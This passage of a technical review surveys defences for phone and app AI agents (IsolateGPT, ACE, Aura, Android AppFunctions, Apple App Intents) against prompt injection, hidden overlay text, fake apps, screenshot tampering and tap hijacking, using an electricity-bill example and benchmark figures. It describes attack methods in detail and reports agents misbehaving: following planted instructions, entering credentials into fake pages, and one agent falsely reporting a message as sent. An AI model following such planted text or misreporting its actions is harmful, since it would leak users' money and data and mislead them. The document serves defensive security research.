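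- **Execution manager hijack.** QuickRide returned instructions in place of a fare, and the execution manager followed them when it reported MetroHail's price.

These demonstrations covered only one task, so they do not give a success rate. But they expose a gap in the earlier test, which concentrated on apps that seek data or actions they should not have. QuickRide only had to answer the user's question, without requesting anything from MetroHail.

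### ACE: planning before any app has a say

Li and colleagues designed ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) to close these routes, assuming that an attacker may control everything about an installed app, including its name, description, code and output.

**The abstract plan.** A planning model sees the user's request and, optionally, some trusted background about the setting. It does not see which apps are installed. It invents the apps it would like to have, each with a description and typed inputs and outputs, and writes a short program that uses them. A simplified plan for the bill might look like this:

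```
bill = FindElectricityBill()
PayBill(bill.payee, bill.account, bill.amount)
SendMessage("flatmate", bill.amount / 2)
```

The programming language is a cut-down form of Python. It allows conditions and loops but excludes features that would make the program hard to check in advance.

To make the concrete plan, ACE then looks for an installed app to fill each role. It discards apps whose descriptions are unlike the role, then a model judges whether each remaining app fits. ACE decides on each pairing of app and role separately, so QuickRide's description cannot affect the choice of MetroHail. It can also check labels on the data before anything runs, and reject a plan that sends bank details to an app not cleared to receive them.

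Each app runs in its own container with the privileges it needs. A coordinating program passes values between the containers and checks each value's type. No model reads the apps' output to decide what happens next.

All three attacks failed against this design. In the hijack, QuickRide returned a paragraph of text instead of the number ACE required. ACE reported a type error for QuickRide and the correct fare for MetroHail.

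ACE also ran the 1,054 original InjecAgent cases without calling the attacker's app. On Agent Security Bench, another set of planted-instruction tests, it called an attacker's app in 3 of 2,000 trials. The researchers did not count these three as violations because the app's description suited the user's task and the planted text played no part. The three cases still illustrate a risk, since ACE could choose a malicious app that convincingly describes itself as a bill-payment service.

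The security score measures only whether the attacker's app ran, so a run would count as secure even if the user's own bank app paid the wrong person. The utility score measures whether ACE called a suitable app, not whether the answer was right. On InjecAgent, the utility score ranged from 60.2% with Qwen-2.5-72B to 85.3% with GPT-4o and o3-mini combined. Some failures happened because no installed app matched the role ACE had invented.

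### Testing isolation on the electricity bill

Isolation helps most against **the leaking message**. The email may contain a request for the user's bank balance, but the mail component has no access to the bank. In IsolateGPT, the mail component would have to request the balance, which should trigger a warning because the request is not in the hub's plan. In the ACE plan above, the message contains half the bill and has no place for a balance.

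The protection depends on how strictly the channel limits the data that can pass through it. A payee's name or a "notes" field can carry an instruction, while an amount that must be a number cannot. If another model reads that instruction, the attacker's text has crossed the boundary in a permitted form. Wu, Roesner and colleagues suggest that software could check dates, whole numbers and web addresses automatically, while free text still needs the user's attention.

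Isolation also leaves each app exposed to malicious text in its own content. A mail app can usually both read and send, so planted text might cause its model to forward a private email without involving the bank. IsolateGPT explicitly treats attacks within a single app as out of scope, although it would still ask the user before sending anything.

**The changed account** gets past these defences. The mail component cannot operate the bank app, but the task requires it to supply an account number. The stranger's number has the right format and travels between the expected apps, so the hub would have no reason to warn the user, and ACE's type check would accept it. The user's money goes to the stranger even though no component exceeds its privileges. Only the final request to approve the payment might prevent this, if the user notices the number.

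Isolation also does not protect against **the bank overlay**. The bank component reads the false payee from its own screen, so keeping the mail out of its context makes no difference.

The overlay suggests a wider difficulty in moving these designs to phones. IsolateGPT and ACE treat each app as a set of functions in a separate process. Giving a screen-driven agent one model for the bank and another for mail would separate the contexts, but both models could still tap anything through the same accessibility service. Separating their privileges would require code that confines each model to its own app. The next section describes Aura, a phone design that does this, with a system agent and an agent for each app.

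### What it costs to share information

Isolation adds the least overhead when apps don't need to share data, but the electricity bill task requires passing information from the mail app to the other two. Both prototypes ran on the same family of tests from LangChain, which makes software for building agents. The table gives the share of correct final results and the average time per request.

| Task | No isolation, GPT-4 | IsolateGPT, GPT-4 | ACE, GPT-4.1 |
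|---|---|---|---|
| One app | 100%, 32.0 s | 100%, 39.2 s | 95%, 11.7 s |
| Many apps | 100%, 30.3 s | 100%, 65.3 s | 80%, 21.0 s |
| Apps that share data | 95%, 24.7 s | 95%, 49.3 s | 86%, 14.7 s |

IsolateGPT completed as many tasks as the system without isolation, but it took about twice as long whenever several apps were involved. The paper's headline figure is an added delay of under 30% for about three-quarters of the requests, but 42 of the 103 requests used no apps. In the tasks where three to five apps shared data, the average time rose from 31.7 to 60.0 seconds. Most of the extra time went on planning and on retrieving stored data, because each spoke has to work out its part of the job again. The researchers started every spoke from scratch and expect that keeping spokes running would reduce the delay. On a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run.

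The ACE column uses a newer model, so its shorter times are not evidence that ACE adds less delay. The lower completion rates suggest that the assistant completes fewer tasks when it plans without seeing the installed apps, but the change of model makes that uncertain too. The tasks are also very different from practical ones such as paying a bill. In the "many apps" test, for example, the assistant spells out a word using 26 apps that each type one letter.

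The timings for IsolateGPT also exclude the time a user would take to respond to permission requests, because the researchers approved them all automatically. Under its protocol, the user must consent at three points in each exchange between apps: when one app seeks a function, when it sends its request and when the answer comes back. The bill task needs two such exchanges, one with mail and one with chat. The payment and the message to the flatmate bring the total to eight permission requests if the user approves each step individually. She can avoid most of them by granting permission for a session or permanently, but a hijacked mail app would then have the same permission.

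Refusing can also interrupt the task. When the user in the travel example declined to share her details, the booking app received neither her medical history nor her name, so the booking failed until she entered the missing information by hand. A finer choice, such as sharing her name but not her surgery, would require more precise descriptions of what each app needs.

A narrow channel can remove the evidence that would reveal a fraud. In the changed-account attack, the bank component receives a valid account number but not the email announcing new payment details. The mail component has that email but no record of which account the user paid last month. Comparing the two account numbers requires information from both apps, so the designer has to deliberately allow some of it to pass between their components.

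## Declared app functions instead of the screen

IsolateGPT and ACE could confine each app because the apps already offered functions to call. The phone can check much less when an agent works through the screen, because everything the agent does in the bank app arrives as a tap or typed text. In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that phone agents should call typed functions that apps publish instead of reading screens. Their design, Aura, combines these functions with an agent for each app and a system component that controls what the agents can do. Google and Apple have also begun to offer app functions, with different safeguards.

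### What a function call allows the phone to check

The table compares the two ways of making the payment in the electricity bill example.

| | Through the bank's screen | Through a declared function |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The bank cannot tell whether the user, an agent or malware tapped | The system can identify the agent that is calling |
| App called | The agent relies on an icon, on-screen text or a package name, which a fake app can copy | The system can check the app's code signature |
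| Inputs | Any tap or text, anywhere on the screen | Only the listed inputs, such as a payee, an account number and an amount |
| Result | The agent judges from a picture whether the payment went through | The app returns a status and typed values |
| Permissions | The agent sees everything on display, including other apps' notifications | The agent can use only the functions it has permission to call |

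Identifying the caller would help app makers as well as users. Some apps treat automated taps as a sign of malware. Zou and colleagues point out that these apps must either weaken that defence or block every agent, including any the customer has chosen to use.

These checks don't verify that the inputs are correct, so a fraudster's account number would pass them, as it would ACE's type check.

### What the Doubao assistant can do to a phone

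The case against screen control is based partly on Zou and colleagues' analysis of Doubao Mobile Assistant, a commercial phone agent from ByteDance with system-level privileges. They examined the permissions of its three main components.

| Component | Main permissions | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kernel | Draw over other apps; read shared storage | Monitoring in the background |
| Assistant | Record audio; read protected settings; list installed apps | Listening to the user and building a profile of the phone |
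| AutoAction | Read the screen's image memory; capture protected video output; inject taps and typing; list, reorder and close running tasks | Running other apps on a virtual display and operating them without the user's involvement |

The researchers call this combination "God Mode" because an attacker who compromised the agent could take over the phone. However, the permissions show only what the software could do. In one test, the assistant failed to capture a page that an app had marked as secure, even though AutoAction had permission to capture protected output.

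The assistant also refused to delete emails or transfer money. The researchers observed that it worked with fewer and fewer third-party apps and blocked high-stakes ones, such as banking and messaging apps. These restrictions reduce the risk, but with them the assistant could not carry out the electricity bill task.

It could still be deceived in the apps it had access to. In individual demonstrations, it opened fake versions of WeChat and Gmail. It also followed a link in a phishing email, copying the address into a browser when the link did not open in the mail app. When a user asked it to forward her latest message, it passed on a verification code without a warning. These demonstrations show that such failures are possible, but do not measure how often they would occur.

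### How Aura divides the work

Aura splits the agent's job between three kinds of component:

- **The system agent** turns the user's request into a plan, chooses the apps and keeps track of progress. It cannot operate other companies' apps directly.
- **App agents** each work for one app in a sandbox and receive only the information they need for their part of the task. Some are simple functions with no model. Others use a model to work through several steps.
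- **The agent kernel** carries every message between the other components and enforces the rules. It runs in a hardware-protected part of the phone. If the phone finds at startup that someone has altered the kernel's code, it disables all agent operations.

This resembles the hub and spokes of IsolateGPT, but Aura adds a signed identity for every agent. A registry run by operating-system vendors, phone manufacturers and other stakeholders issues each agent an identity card:

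card = Sign<sub>registry</sub>(identifier ‖ public key ‖ S<sub>max</sub>)

The symbol ‖ means that the registry joins the three items before signing them. The identifier covers the developer, the app's code and the user's account. S<sub>max</sub> is the largest set of permissions and network domains that the agent may ever request. The registry checks this set before signing and would, for example, reject a calculator that requested camera access.

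The phone creates a matching private key and keeps it in protected hardware. When an app agent starts, the kernel verifies its card and gives it a session token that works only for that process. A fake bank app can copy the real bank's name and icon, but it cannot get the real bank's card or use the real bank's token.

For each step of a task, the system agent's model works out the smallest set of permissions the step requires, P<sub>req</sub>. The kernel then checks whether all of these permissions are within the agent's limit, S<sub>max</sub> (P<sub>req</sub> ⊆ S<sub>max</sub>), and rejects the request if any are not. If the request is within the limit but the agent does not yet hold a permission it needs, the kernel asks the user.

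The limit therefore applies even if planted text has misled the model. But it has to allow the app's ordinary work. A mail agent needs to read and send email, so S<sub>max</sub> alone would not prevent it from forwarding a private email to a stranger.

The list of network domains has a similar weakness. Before an app agent sends data off the phone, the kernel checks the destination against the domains on the agent's card. If the destination isn't listed, the kernel blocks the request and alerts the user. This would stop a hijacked mail agent from uploading the mailbox to an attacker's server, but not from emailing the same material to the attacker, because that email would leave through the mail company's server.

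### The electricity bill in Aura

Zou and colleagues do not use this example, but under their rules the task would run roughly as follows:

1. The system agent plans to fetch the bill, pay it and message the flatmate. The kernel checks the identity cards of the mail, bank and chat agents.
2. The mail agent finds the bill and returns the payee, account number and amount, signed with its key.
3. The kernel verifies the signature and labels the values as tainted because they came from outside the phone's trusted components.
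4. The system agent asks the bank agent to make the payment. The kernel pauses the request because a payment is a critical action and its inputs are tainted. The user sees a confirmation card.
5. The chat agent receives the flatmate's name and the amount she owes. The kernel checks the network destination and the action before the message leaves. Half of a tainted amount is still tainted, so a strict reading of the rules would require the user to approve this step too.

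The bank overlay no longer affects the payment by misleading the bank agent, because the agent does not read the payment screen. An overlay could still mislead the user if it covered something she had to read herself.

The changed account number passes the identity checks because the mail agent's signature proves only that the number came from the mail agent, not that the account belongs to the electricity company. The taint label makes the kernel stop and ask the user, so protecting her money depends on her noticing the new number.

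**The leaking message** is harder to rule out. The mail agent cannot read the bank balance, but the system agent's model receives the results from all the app agents in one context. Aura wraps each result in tags and tells the model to treat the contents as data. If the mail agent returned planted instructions and the model still followed them, the system agent could request the balance from the bank agent and pass it to the chat agent. Li and colleagues exploited this weakness in IsolateGPT and closed it in ACE.

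Aura has other checks that might catch the leak. A filter scans for sensitive details and suspicious instructions, and a second model compares each critical action with the user's request and the steps so far. The domain list would not help, because the message would go to the chat company's usual server.

The kernel also doesn't inspect the raw content inside each app, so it may approve an instruction such as "post a comment" without checking what the comment is responding to. Zou and colleagues ask app developers to add their own checks for this content. They suggest that a financial app should use strict pattern matching and fixed rules to catch unverified transfers, while a social media app could use a small model to detect harmful posts.

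An optional faster mode weakens the protection in another way. Once an agent has passed the full check for one type of operation, the kernel runs later requests of that type immediately and checks them in the background. If a request fails this check, the kernel withdraws the privilege and alerts the user, but it can't stop a message that has already left the phone.

### What Aura's test measured

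Zou and colleagues tested Aura on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench. They measured utility on 35 low-risk tasks, such as setting an alarm, and attack success rate (ASR) on 45 high-risk tasks. The baselines were two versions of the Doubao assistant, one of which uses more intensive reasoning.

| Agent | Utility, low-risk tasks | ASR, all high-risk tasks | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Standard | 74.3% (26 of 35) | 42.2% (19 of 45) | 441 s |
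| Doubao-Pro | 77.1% (27 of 35) | 40.0% (18 of 45) | 513 s |
| Aura | 94.3% (33 of 35) | 4.4% (2 of 45) | 69 s |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference in attack success rate, although the exact 95% confidence interval for Aura's rate runs from about 0.5% to 15%. The difference in utility between Aura and Doubao-Pro is less certain, with a p-value of about 0.08 from Fisher's exact test, which treats the runs as independent.

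Of the 45 high-risk tasks in this test, 35 check whether the agent recognises something harmful in an otherwise ordinary job, such as private information, offensive content or an unethical request. Only the other 10 contain indirect prompt injection, so the ASR mostly doesn't measure attacks by an outsider, despite its name. The next table shows where the baselines failed. Its rows add up to 46 because one task counts under both private information and bias.

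| Type of high-risk task | Doubao-Standard | Doubao-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Private information | 7 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Ethical compliance | 9 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Bias and fairness | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Offensiveness | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Both baselines resisted every injection, so Aura could not improve on them there. Its entire advantage comes from the other 35 tasks, on which the baselines failed more than half the time and Aura failed at most twice. These results are evidence that Aura refuses harmful requests more reliably. They provide almost no evidence on whether declared functions protect an agent from planted instructions, and the test did not include the hostile overlays and fake apps that motivated the design.

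The comparison also changes several things at once. The Doubao assistant operated apps through their screens. Aura ran on a simulated phone, used Gemini-3-Flash for its agents and called mock functions that the researchers had written. The difference in refusals could come from the model, its instructions, the extra checks or the functions. Running the same model on the same functions without the kernel would help separate these explanations.

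Three of the researchers' case studies suggest that the models' judgement played a large part:

- A user asked the agent to complete a memo that described illegal chemical production. The baselines did so despite a warning in the memo. Aura received the full text through a function, and its filter and second model blocked the request.
- A user asked the agent to forward a memo containing a passcode, although the memo said not to share the passcode. The baseline sent it. Aura's second model noticed the conflict and stopped the message.
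- A user asked for a comment on a post that contained hate speech. The baseline posted a supportive comment, but Aura's social media agent refused.

The functions gave Aura cleaner text, but a model still had to recognise the problem in each case. An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a document. In the passcode case, the memo's restriction was legitimate, and following it protected the user.

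The functions probably account for more of the gain in utility and speed. The Doubao assistant got stuck while sharing a file over Bluetooth because the list of devices kept changing. On a phone without a SIM card, it reported sending a message even though the screen showed an error. A function can avoid both problems by returning a list or a clear "failed" status. But mock functions also let Aura avoid the slow networks, login screens and incomplete interfaces of real apps, so the 69-second average may not carry over to a real phone.

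Aura's two utility failures came from its models. In one, the system agent misread a success signal and called the same function repeatedly until it reached the 800-second limit. In the other, the second model blocked a harmless action. The paper does not report how many times Aura asked the user for approval.

### What Android offers

Android's AppFunctions implement part of this proposal. A developer marks a function in the app's code and describes what it does. Google's library then produces a schema that Android adds to an index. The assistant searches the index, chooses a function and fills in its inputs. Google compares the functions to tools in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services, but the calls run on the phone and can use the app's current state.

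Only authorised system assistants can call another app's functions, but Google's overview does not describe confirmation of risky actions, defences against planted instructions, or anything like Aura's signed limit on what each agent may do.

Some confirmation may happen elsewhere in the system. InfoQ (2026) reported that when Google announced AppFunctions and screen automation, it promised mandatory confirmation for sensitive actions such as purchases, and that users could watch the agent's progress and take over. These are product descriptions, and neither source reports security test results.

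In May 2026, Google was privately testing the connection between app functions and Gemini with trusted testers. Developers can now apply for a preview programme, but only people on an app's tester list can use its functions through Gemini until Google's system lists the app as published.

### What Apple offers

Apple's equivalent is App Intents, a framework that lets an app make its actions available to Siri. When an action follows one of Apple's standard schemas, the model behind Siri can call it as a tool. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a conference session for developers, explains how an attacker could use planted instructions to misuse these actions and how the system responds.

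Typed functions still allow both of the attack effects that the session distinguishes, data poisoning and action poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the inputs to an action, for instance so that the agent sends the attacker a message meant for the user's mother. In action poisoning, the attacker changes which action the agent takes. For example, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the agent instead opens a malicious web address with the email's contents attached.

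Apple attaches risk information to each schema. For example, a schema for deleting photos is labelled "destructive", and any app action that adopts the schema inherits the label. Before an action runs, the system estimates its risk from this fixed information and the current state of the phone. If the estimated risk is high, the system asks the user to confirm the action and blocks it if they decline. Developers who use the schemas get this check without writing code for it.

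Siri is available from the lock screen, so the system can also require the user to unlock the phone before an action runs. Each schema has a default rule for this, which a developer can make stricter but not weaker. Snyder (2026), who runs the app security testing vendor NowSecure, warns in *iOS 27 Security* that developers must set the rule themselves for custom actions that do not use a schema. If a developer forgets, someone who picks up a locked phone might be able to trigger the action, which is a particular concern for banking apps.

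Developers who build their own agents with Apple's Foundation Models framework can add a check that runs before every function call. In Apple's example, an agent for tea drinkers has to ask the user before it orders tea. If the user refuses, the check returns an error and the order function never runs. This control is deterministic, meaning the code enforces it whatever the model decides. Apple recommends such controls as a baseline and says that preventing indirect prompt injection is still an open research problem. Apple's session does not report how well any of its measures work.

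### Text inside a typed result

A value of a type such as "number" or "date" can hardly hold an instruction, but many useful functions need text. In Google's recipe example, the email function takes a search phrase and returns a list of email summaries, and the assistant's model has to find the ingredients in them. It would have to find the account number for the electricity bill in the same way, so the model would still read the stranger's words.

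A harmless-looking text field can carry an attack from one task to another. Apple gives the example of a kitchen timer with an optional label. Planted text could cause the model to create a timer whose label contains further instructions. When the user later asks to see her timers, the label enters a new context, where it could influence the agent again. So although creating a timer does little damage in itself, Apple does not treat it as always safe to do without confirmation.

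Attacks through tool output had a low success rate in MobileWorldSafety, but app developers still have good reason to reduce the amount of free text. A bank could offer a function that pays a saved payee and accepts only a choice from the user's list and an amount, leaving no field for a changed account number. Adding a new payee would be a separate function, which the user would have to approve or complete herself. This design would suit a regular electricity bill, but it would not help the user judge whether a new payee was genuine.

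### Apps that publish nothing

All of these protections depend on app makers publishing functions, and some app makers have commercial reasons not to. Zou and colleagues describe large apps such as WeChat and Taobao as "walled gardens" that resist screen-driven agents. An agent that goes straight to a purchase skips the recommendations and advertisements the company wants the user to see. It can also extract data that gives the company a competitive advantage.

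Declared functions address some of these objections. The company can decide which actions and data to make available, and it can recognise the agent instead of treating it as possible malware. Zou and colleagues hope that apps will eventually compete to carry out users' requests through agents. But a function call also skips the advertisements, and the paper does not test whether companies would accept that in return for more control. A shop might publish a function for tracking a delivery but offer product search only on the screen.

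Google's other approach is to have Gemini operate apps through the screen. According to InfoQ, this requires no extra code from app makers, so it can reach apps that have no declared functions. It also brings back the risks of screen control. If the mail app declares functions but the bank's app does not, the agent might receive the bill as structured data and then type the account number into the bank's payment screen, where an overlay can still mislead it.

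## Checking that the screen is genuine

A screen-driven agent can pay an electricity bill safely only if the payment screen it reads is the bank's. The agent's input is authentic when it receives what the intended app drew, with nothing added, removed or replaced.

Authentic input can still be false, as when a mail app displays a stranger's fraudulent email exactly as it arrived. Authenticity checks can catch a fake bank page or a hidden line of text, but they can't determine whether the agent should believe or obey that email.

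### Seven attacks on five phone agents

Zhang and colleagues tested five open-source agents that run on a PC and control a phone through Android's debugging interface: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. They put a hostile app on the phone and ran 20 trials of each attack.

| Attack | What the hostile app does | Permission it needs | Agents affected, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
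| Faint text | Draws text over the screen that is too faint for a person to see | Draw over other apps | 5 |
| Text outside the visible display | Places text under the rounded corners or the camera cutout | Draw over other apps | 5 |
| Fake login page | Opens an imitation of another app's login page | Accessibility service | 5 |
| Screenshot replacement | Alters a saved screenshot before the agent collects it | Shared storage | 4 |
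| Intercepted typing | Receives text that the agent broadcasts to a keyboard app | None | 3 |
| Recorded typing | Reads text as the agent enters it | Accessibility service | 5 |
| Commands on the PC | Plants text that the PC then runs as a command | Depends on how it plants the text | 4 |

Every agent was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks, and Mobile-Agent-v3 was vulnerable to all of them. In the fake-login test, each agent was told to log in to WeChat, and the hostile app displayed its own page in front when WeChat opened. All five agents entered the credentials in every trial.

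The two attacks on typing and the attack on the PC exploit what the agent sends, so checking the screen would not stop them. Developers can fix the PC attack as Open-AutoGLM already does, by passing typed text as data instead of building it into a command. They can also restrict which apps may receive the agent's typing.

However, an attacker can combine attacks on the screen and the PC. In a demonstration against AppAgent, faint text made the agent wait, which gave the hostile app more time to alter the next screenshot. The PC then ran text from the altered screenshot as a command. The hostile app needed only the overlay and storage permissions.

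The study shows that these attacks are feasible but does not measure how often they would succeed in ordinary use. They require a hostile app on the phone, and the user must have turned on debugging. The researchers did not test manufacturers' built-in assistants. The Hacker News, a security news site, checked the five projects on 17 July 2026 and found that the vulnerable code it looked for was still there. The study's first author told the site that the maintainers had not responded to his team's private reports.

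### Text that only the agent can read

Zhang and colleagues tested whether six vision models could read a harmless sentence displayed over the screen at several levels of opacity. At 2% opacity, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it in all 20 trials, Qwen3-VL-Plus in 19 and AutoGLM-Phone in 18. According to earlier work cited in the paper, people typically cannot see text below about 5% opacity.

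A trial succeeded if the model read the sentence, which contained no instruction. The result therefore shows that an attacker can reliably deliver hidden text, but whether the agent follows it depends on the text and the model.

A proposed defence is to process each screenshot before the model sees it. Text at 2% opacity changes a pixel's brightness by at most about 5 levels out of 255. Software could flatten such small differences to remove the text, or exaggerate them so that a filter can find it. Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting the contrast, which they did not test and expect to give only partial protection. Stronger filtering would also erase legitimate pale text, such as small print. In another of their experiments, models recognised an image hidden in a screenshot's colours without any change in brightness, so a filter that checks only brightness would miss it.

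Text under the edges of the display needs a different remedy. Screenshots are rectangular even when the phone's display has rounded corners, so they include pixels the user never sees. On a Google Pixel 4, one corner hides a strip about 78 pixels wide near the top of the screen. Apps can get the shape of the corners and cutouts from Android, so an agent could blank out those areas in its screenshots, but the researchers describe this as a workaround and did not test it.

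The accessibility tree can also contain text that the user can't see. Deivasigamani and colleagues tested nine attacks in which planted text asked the agent to report the phone's build number. Three of them concern whether the screen is genuine: one hides the instruction in a test app's tree, and two use overlays. The next table shows how often each of the three succeeded on physical phones with two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, and two open-weight models, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6.

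| Planted text | MobileRun, Gemma4 | MobileRun, Qwen3.6 | Mobile-Use, Gemma4 | Mobile-Use, Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden in the tree | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overlay during a browser task | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Browser overlay during a task in another app | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Hidden text worked at least as well as the overlays in every column. Even the most resistant combination, Mobile-Use with Qwen3.6, took at least one step towards the attacker's goal in four of its five hidden-text trials. The samples are small, and Deivasigamani and colleagues warn that settings left over from one trial may have affected the next.

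Giving the model screenshots as well as the tree did not help it resist text that appears only in the tree, even though a screenshot should expose such text. In MobileRun, the hidden-text attack succeeded in 16 of 20 trials both with and without screenshots. Across all the attacks, adding screenshots reduced the attack success rate for Gemma4 from 0.89 to 0.62 in MobileRun's planning mode, but raised it slightly, from 0.85 to 0.90, in the simpler mode.

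A more reliable check would use code to compare the two sources and flag any text that appears in only one. Deivasigamani and colleagues propose this but have not tested it. Legitimate apps would cause some false alarms, because they put icon descriptions in the tree for screen-reader users, and some draw text as graphics without adding it to the tree. A strict rule would therefore remove information the agent needs.

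The researchers also recommend recording each element's source app and whether the user can see it. Neither measure would have stopped their most successful attack, which worked in all 20 trials. It altered a guide that MobileRun uses to plan its work in an app, and that guide never appears on the screen or in the tree.

### Protecting the screenshot on its way to the model

Some agents ask the phone to save a screenshot in shared storage and then copy the file to the PC. Zhang and colleagues measured a gap of 50 to 500 milliseconds between the two steps, averaging about 210. In at least 19 of 20 trials against each of the four agents that worked this way, a hostile app with access to the same storage altered the screenshot before it was copied. The model received the altered screenshot while the user still saw the real screen.

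MobA avoids the problem by sending the image straight to the PC without saving it on the phone. Zhang and colleagues recommend this approach. They also suggest taking several screenshots in quick succession and checking that they match, although an attacker who altered all of them consistently might still evade this check.

An agent that runs on the phone could apply the same principle by keeping the image in protected memory, which other apps cannot access, until the model has read it. This protects the image only after the phone has captured it, so an overlay already on the screen would still appear in the image the agent receives.

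### Establishing which app drew the screen

The fake login page succeeded because the agents identified WeChat by its appearance. Android provides better evidence, since each element in the accessibility tree carries the package name of the app that supplied it. Zhang and colleagues propose checking the foreground app against a list of apps expected for the task. If the agent expected WeChat and found another package, it would stop before entering a password.

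Package names can be faked, though, and AgentScan's fake apps successfully used those of real apps. A signing certificate is much harder to fake, because Android requires developers to sign their apps and an attacker cannot produce the bank's signature without the bank's private key. An agent could store the bank's certificate and check it before each session, much as Aura checks signed identities for its app agents. This would stop a fake bank app, but not an overlay on top of the real one. None of the studies described here measured how well certificate checks protect a screen-driven agent.

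*From Observations to Authorized Actions* (Ahn and Lee, 2026) tests a modified version of Android that logs which app each element came from when an agent reads the accessibility tree. When the agent calls a function that sends a message, the system checks which apps the agent has read from in the previous 60 seconds. It withholds the message if any of those apps is untrusted and the user has not confirmed the action.

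The agents, running on two small open-weight models, chose the attacker's recipient in all 19 recorded attack trials, and the system blocked every message. But it also blocked all 20 legitimate messages that the researchers tried to send after the agent had read the same untrusted content. In another test, it stopped a harmless task because the agent had recently read an untrusted app during an earlier task.

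The electricity bill would pose the same problem. If the system treated the mail app as untrusted, it would withhold the payment until the user confirmed it. If it treated the mail app as trusted, it would also trust every email in the app, because its record includes the app but not the sender.

Web pages inside an app create a similar gap. Ahn and Lee displayed one page inside another and found that the accessibility data they inspected named the app but not the website each page came from. An advertisement embedded in a shop's page could therefore appear to come from the same source as the shop's own text. The experiment used declared functions to send messages and did not include overlays, so it shows that Android can record sources but not that recording them would stop the bank overlay.

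### Protections that Android already has

The secure-window flag, which keeps a window out of screenshots, protects private information from any app that records the screen. It does not verify that what the agent sees is genuine. It also leaves the accessibility tree available, so a hostile accessibility service could still read the payment details.

Blocking capture everywhere would prevent much useful work. Most phone agents use screenshots as their main view of the screen, according to *PriMobiBench* (2026), a benchmark of privacy leaks in such agents. If the bank marked its payment page as secure, an agent that relied on screenshots would see a blank area in place of the payee and the confirm button, and could not pay the bill. The flag applies to a whole window, so the bank could not use it to hide the user's balance while leaving the payee visible on the same page.

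The flag may even help an attacker who draws an overlay. In a screenshot of the whole display, Android blanks out the secure window but may still show an ordinary window on top of it. The agent could then see the attacker's text without the bank's page behind it.

Since Android 12, an app can also have the system hide other apps' overlays while its own window is open. It can also reject touches that arrive while another window covers the point of contact. Hiding overlays protects an agent better because it removes the false text before the agent reads it, whereas rejecting touches takes effect only when the agent taps.

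Both protections depend on the bank's developers using them. Neither stops an attacker who opens a full page instead of an overlay. *MobileProbe* (2026), a study of attacks on phone agents, points out that opening a full page requires no extra permission. Zhang and colleagues' fake login page worked this way, although the hostile app used an accessibility service to detect when WeChat opened.

### Looking again before the tap

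A genuine screen can change between the moment an agent captures it and the moment it taps. Qian and colleagues exploited this gap with a hostile app that displayed a harmless button exactly where a sensitive one would appear once another app came to the front. The attack needed no overlay or planted instruction, and the single-tap version worked every time on all six agents.

They also found that restricting an agent to certain apps could make longer attacks easier. When a forbidden app appeared, the agent treated it as an error and went back to the hostile app, which could then redirect the next tap. The list of expected apps that Zhang and colleagues propose therefore needs to block the tap before it lands, because sending the agent back afterwards may restart the attack.

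The best test of such a check comes from desktop computers. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, built one for agents on Ubuntu Linux, where the average delay between screenshot and action was 6.51 seconds. Just before each click, the software takes another screenshot and makes three comparisons:

1. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target with the same area in the earlier screenshot. It uses a similarity score on which identical images get 1, and cancels the click if the score is below 0.92.
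2. It counts the pixels that have changed noticeably elsewhere, and cancels if they make up more than 0.2% of the screen.
3. It looks for new windows with titles that contain words such as "security" or "warning", and cancels if it finds any.

The check stopped all 180 attacks that used an overlay or a hidden window, and added less than 0.1 seconds per action. The first comparison was needed in the 45 hidden-window trials because the attacker's window already existed when the agent took its first screenshot, so it did not count as new. Without the check, the hidden window captured the agent's click in all 45 trials, but the overlays did so in only 30 of 135, so many of the overlays that the check stopped would have failed anyway.

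The check failed when the attacker changed a web page without changing its appearance. A transparent layer over the page sent the agent's order to the attacker in 44 of 45 trials. In the remaining trial, the check raised an alarm only because of an unrelated animation.

Xu reports no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 12%. If a task took 30 taps and false alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per tap would interrupt nearly half of such tasks. Phones could also produce more false alarms than the quiet desktop used in the test. On a Pixel 4, 0.2% of the screen is a square about 70 pixels wide, so an ordinary notification could cancel a tap. Developers would have to set new thresholds and test them on phones.

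*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) proposes a check for agents that work in a web browser. The browser monitors the page's structure, text and layout while the model is processing, and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. This can catch a changed price or a disabled button, but it covers only the browser. The paper also compares ten agents and finds that agents that select a page element are often less affected by layout changes than agents that click at coordinates. If the chosen element has gone, the action usually fails instead of landing on something else.

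A short gap remains between any check and the tap. *Atomicity for Agents* puts this gap at around 100 milliseconds in its design, while the fake login page in Zhang and colleagues' study appeared within 50 milliseconds of the real app opening. An attacker could in principle change the screen during the gap, but would have to time the change very precisely. Android could close the gap by delivering a tap only if the expected app's window was still there. The agents that Qian and colleagues tested had no way to request this.

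### Testing the bank overlay

In the bank-overlay attack, the hostile app may cover part of the payment page before the agent captures the screen, so that the agent reads a false payee. It may instead cover the page after the capture, so that the agent taps a false button. None of the studies tested this case, so the table shows how each defence would probably perform, judging from how it works.

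| Defence | Overlay there before the capture | Overlay appears after the capture | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected screenshot memory | Misses it | Misses it | MobA's direct transfer prevented file tampering |
| Record of which app owns each window | Catches it | Catches it if repeated before the tap | Tested on a modified Android, without overlays |
| Hiding other apps' overlays | Removes it | Removes it | Existing Android feature, not tested with agents in these studies |
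| Signing certificate | Misses it, because the bank app is real | Misses it | Proposed |
| Comparing the screenshot with the tree | Catches it if the bank's tree contains the payee | Catches it if repeated before the tap | Proposed |
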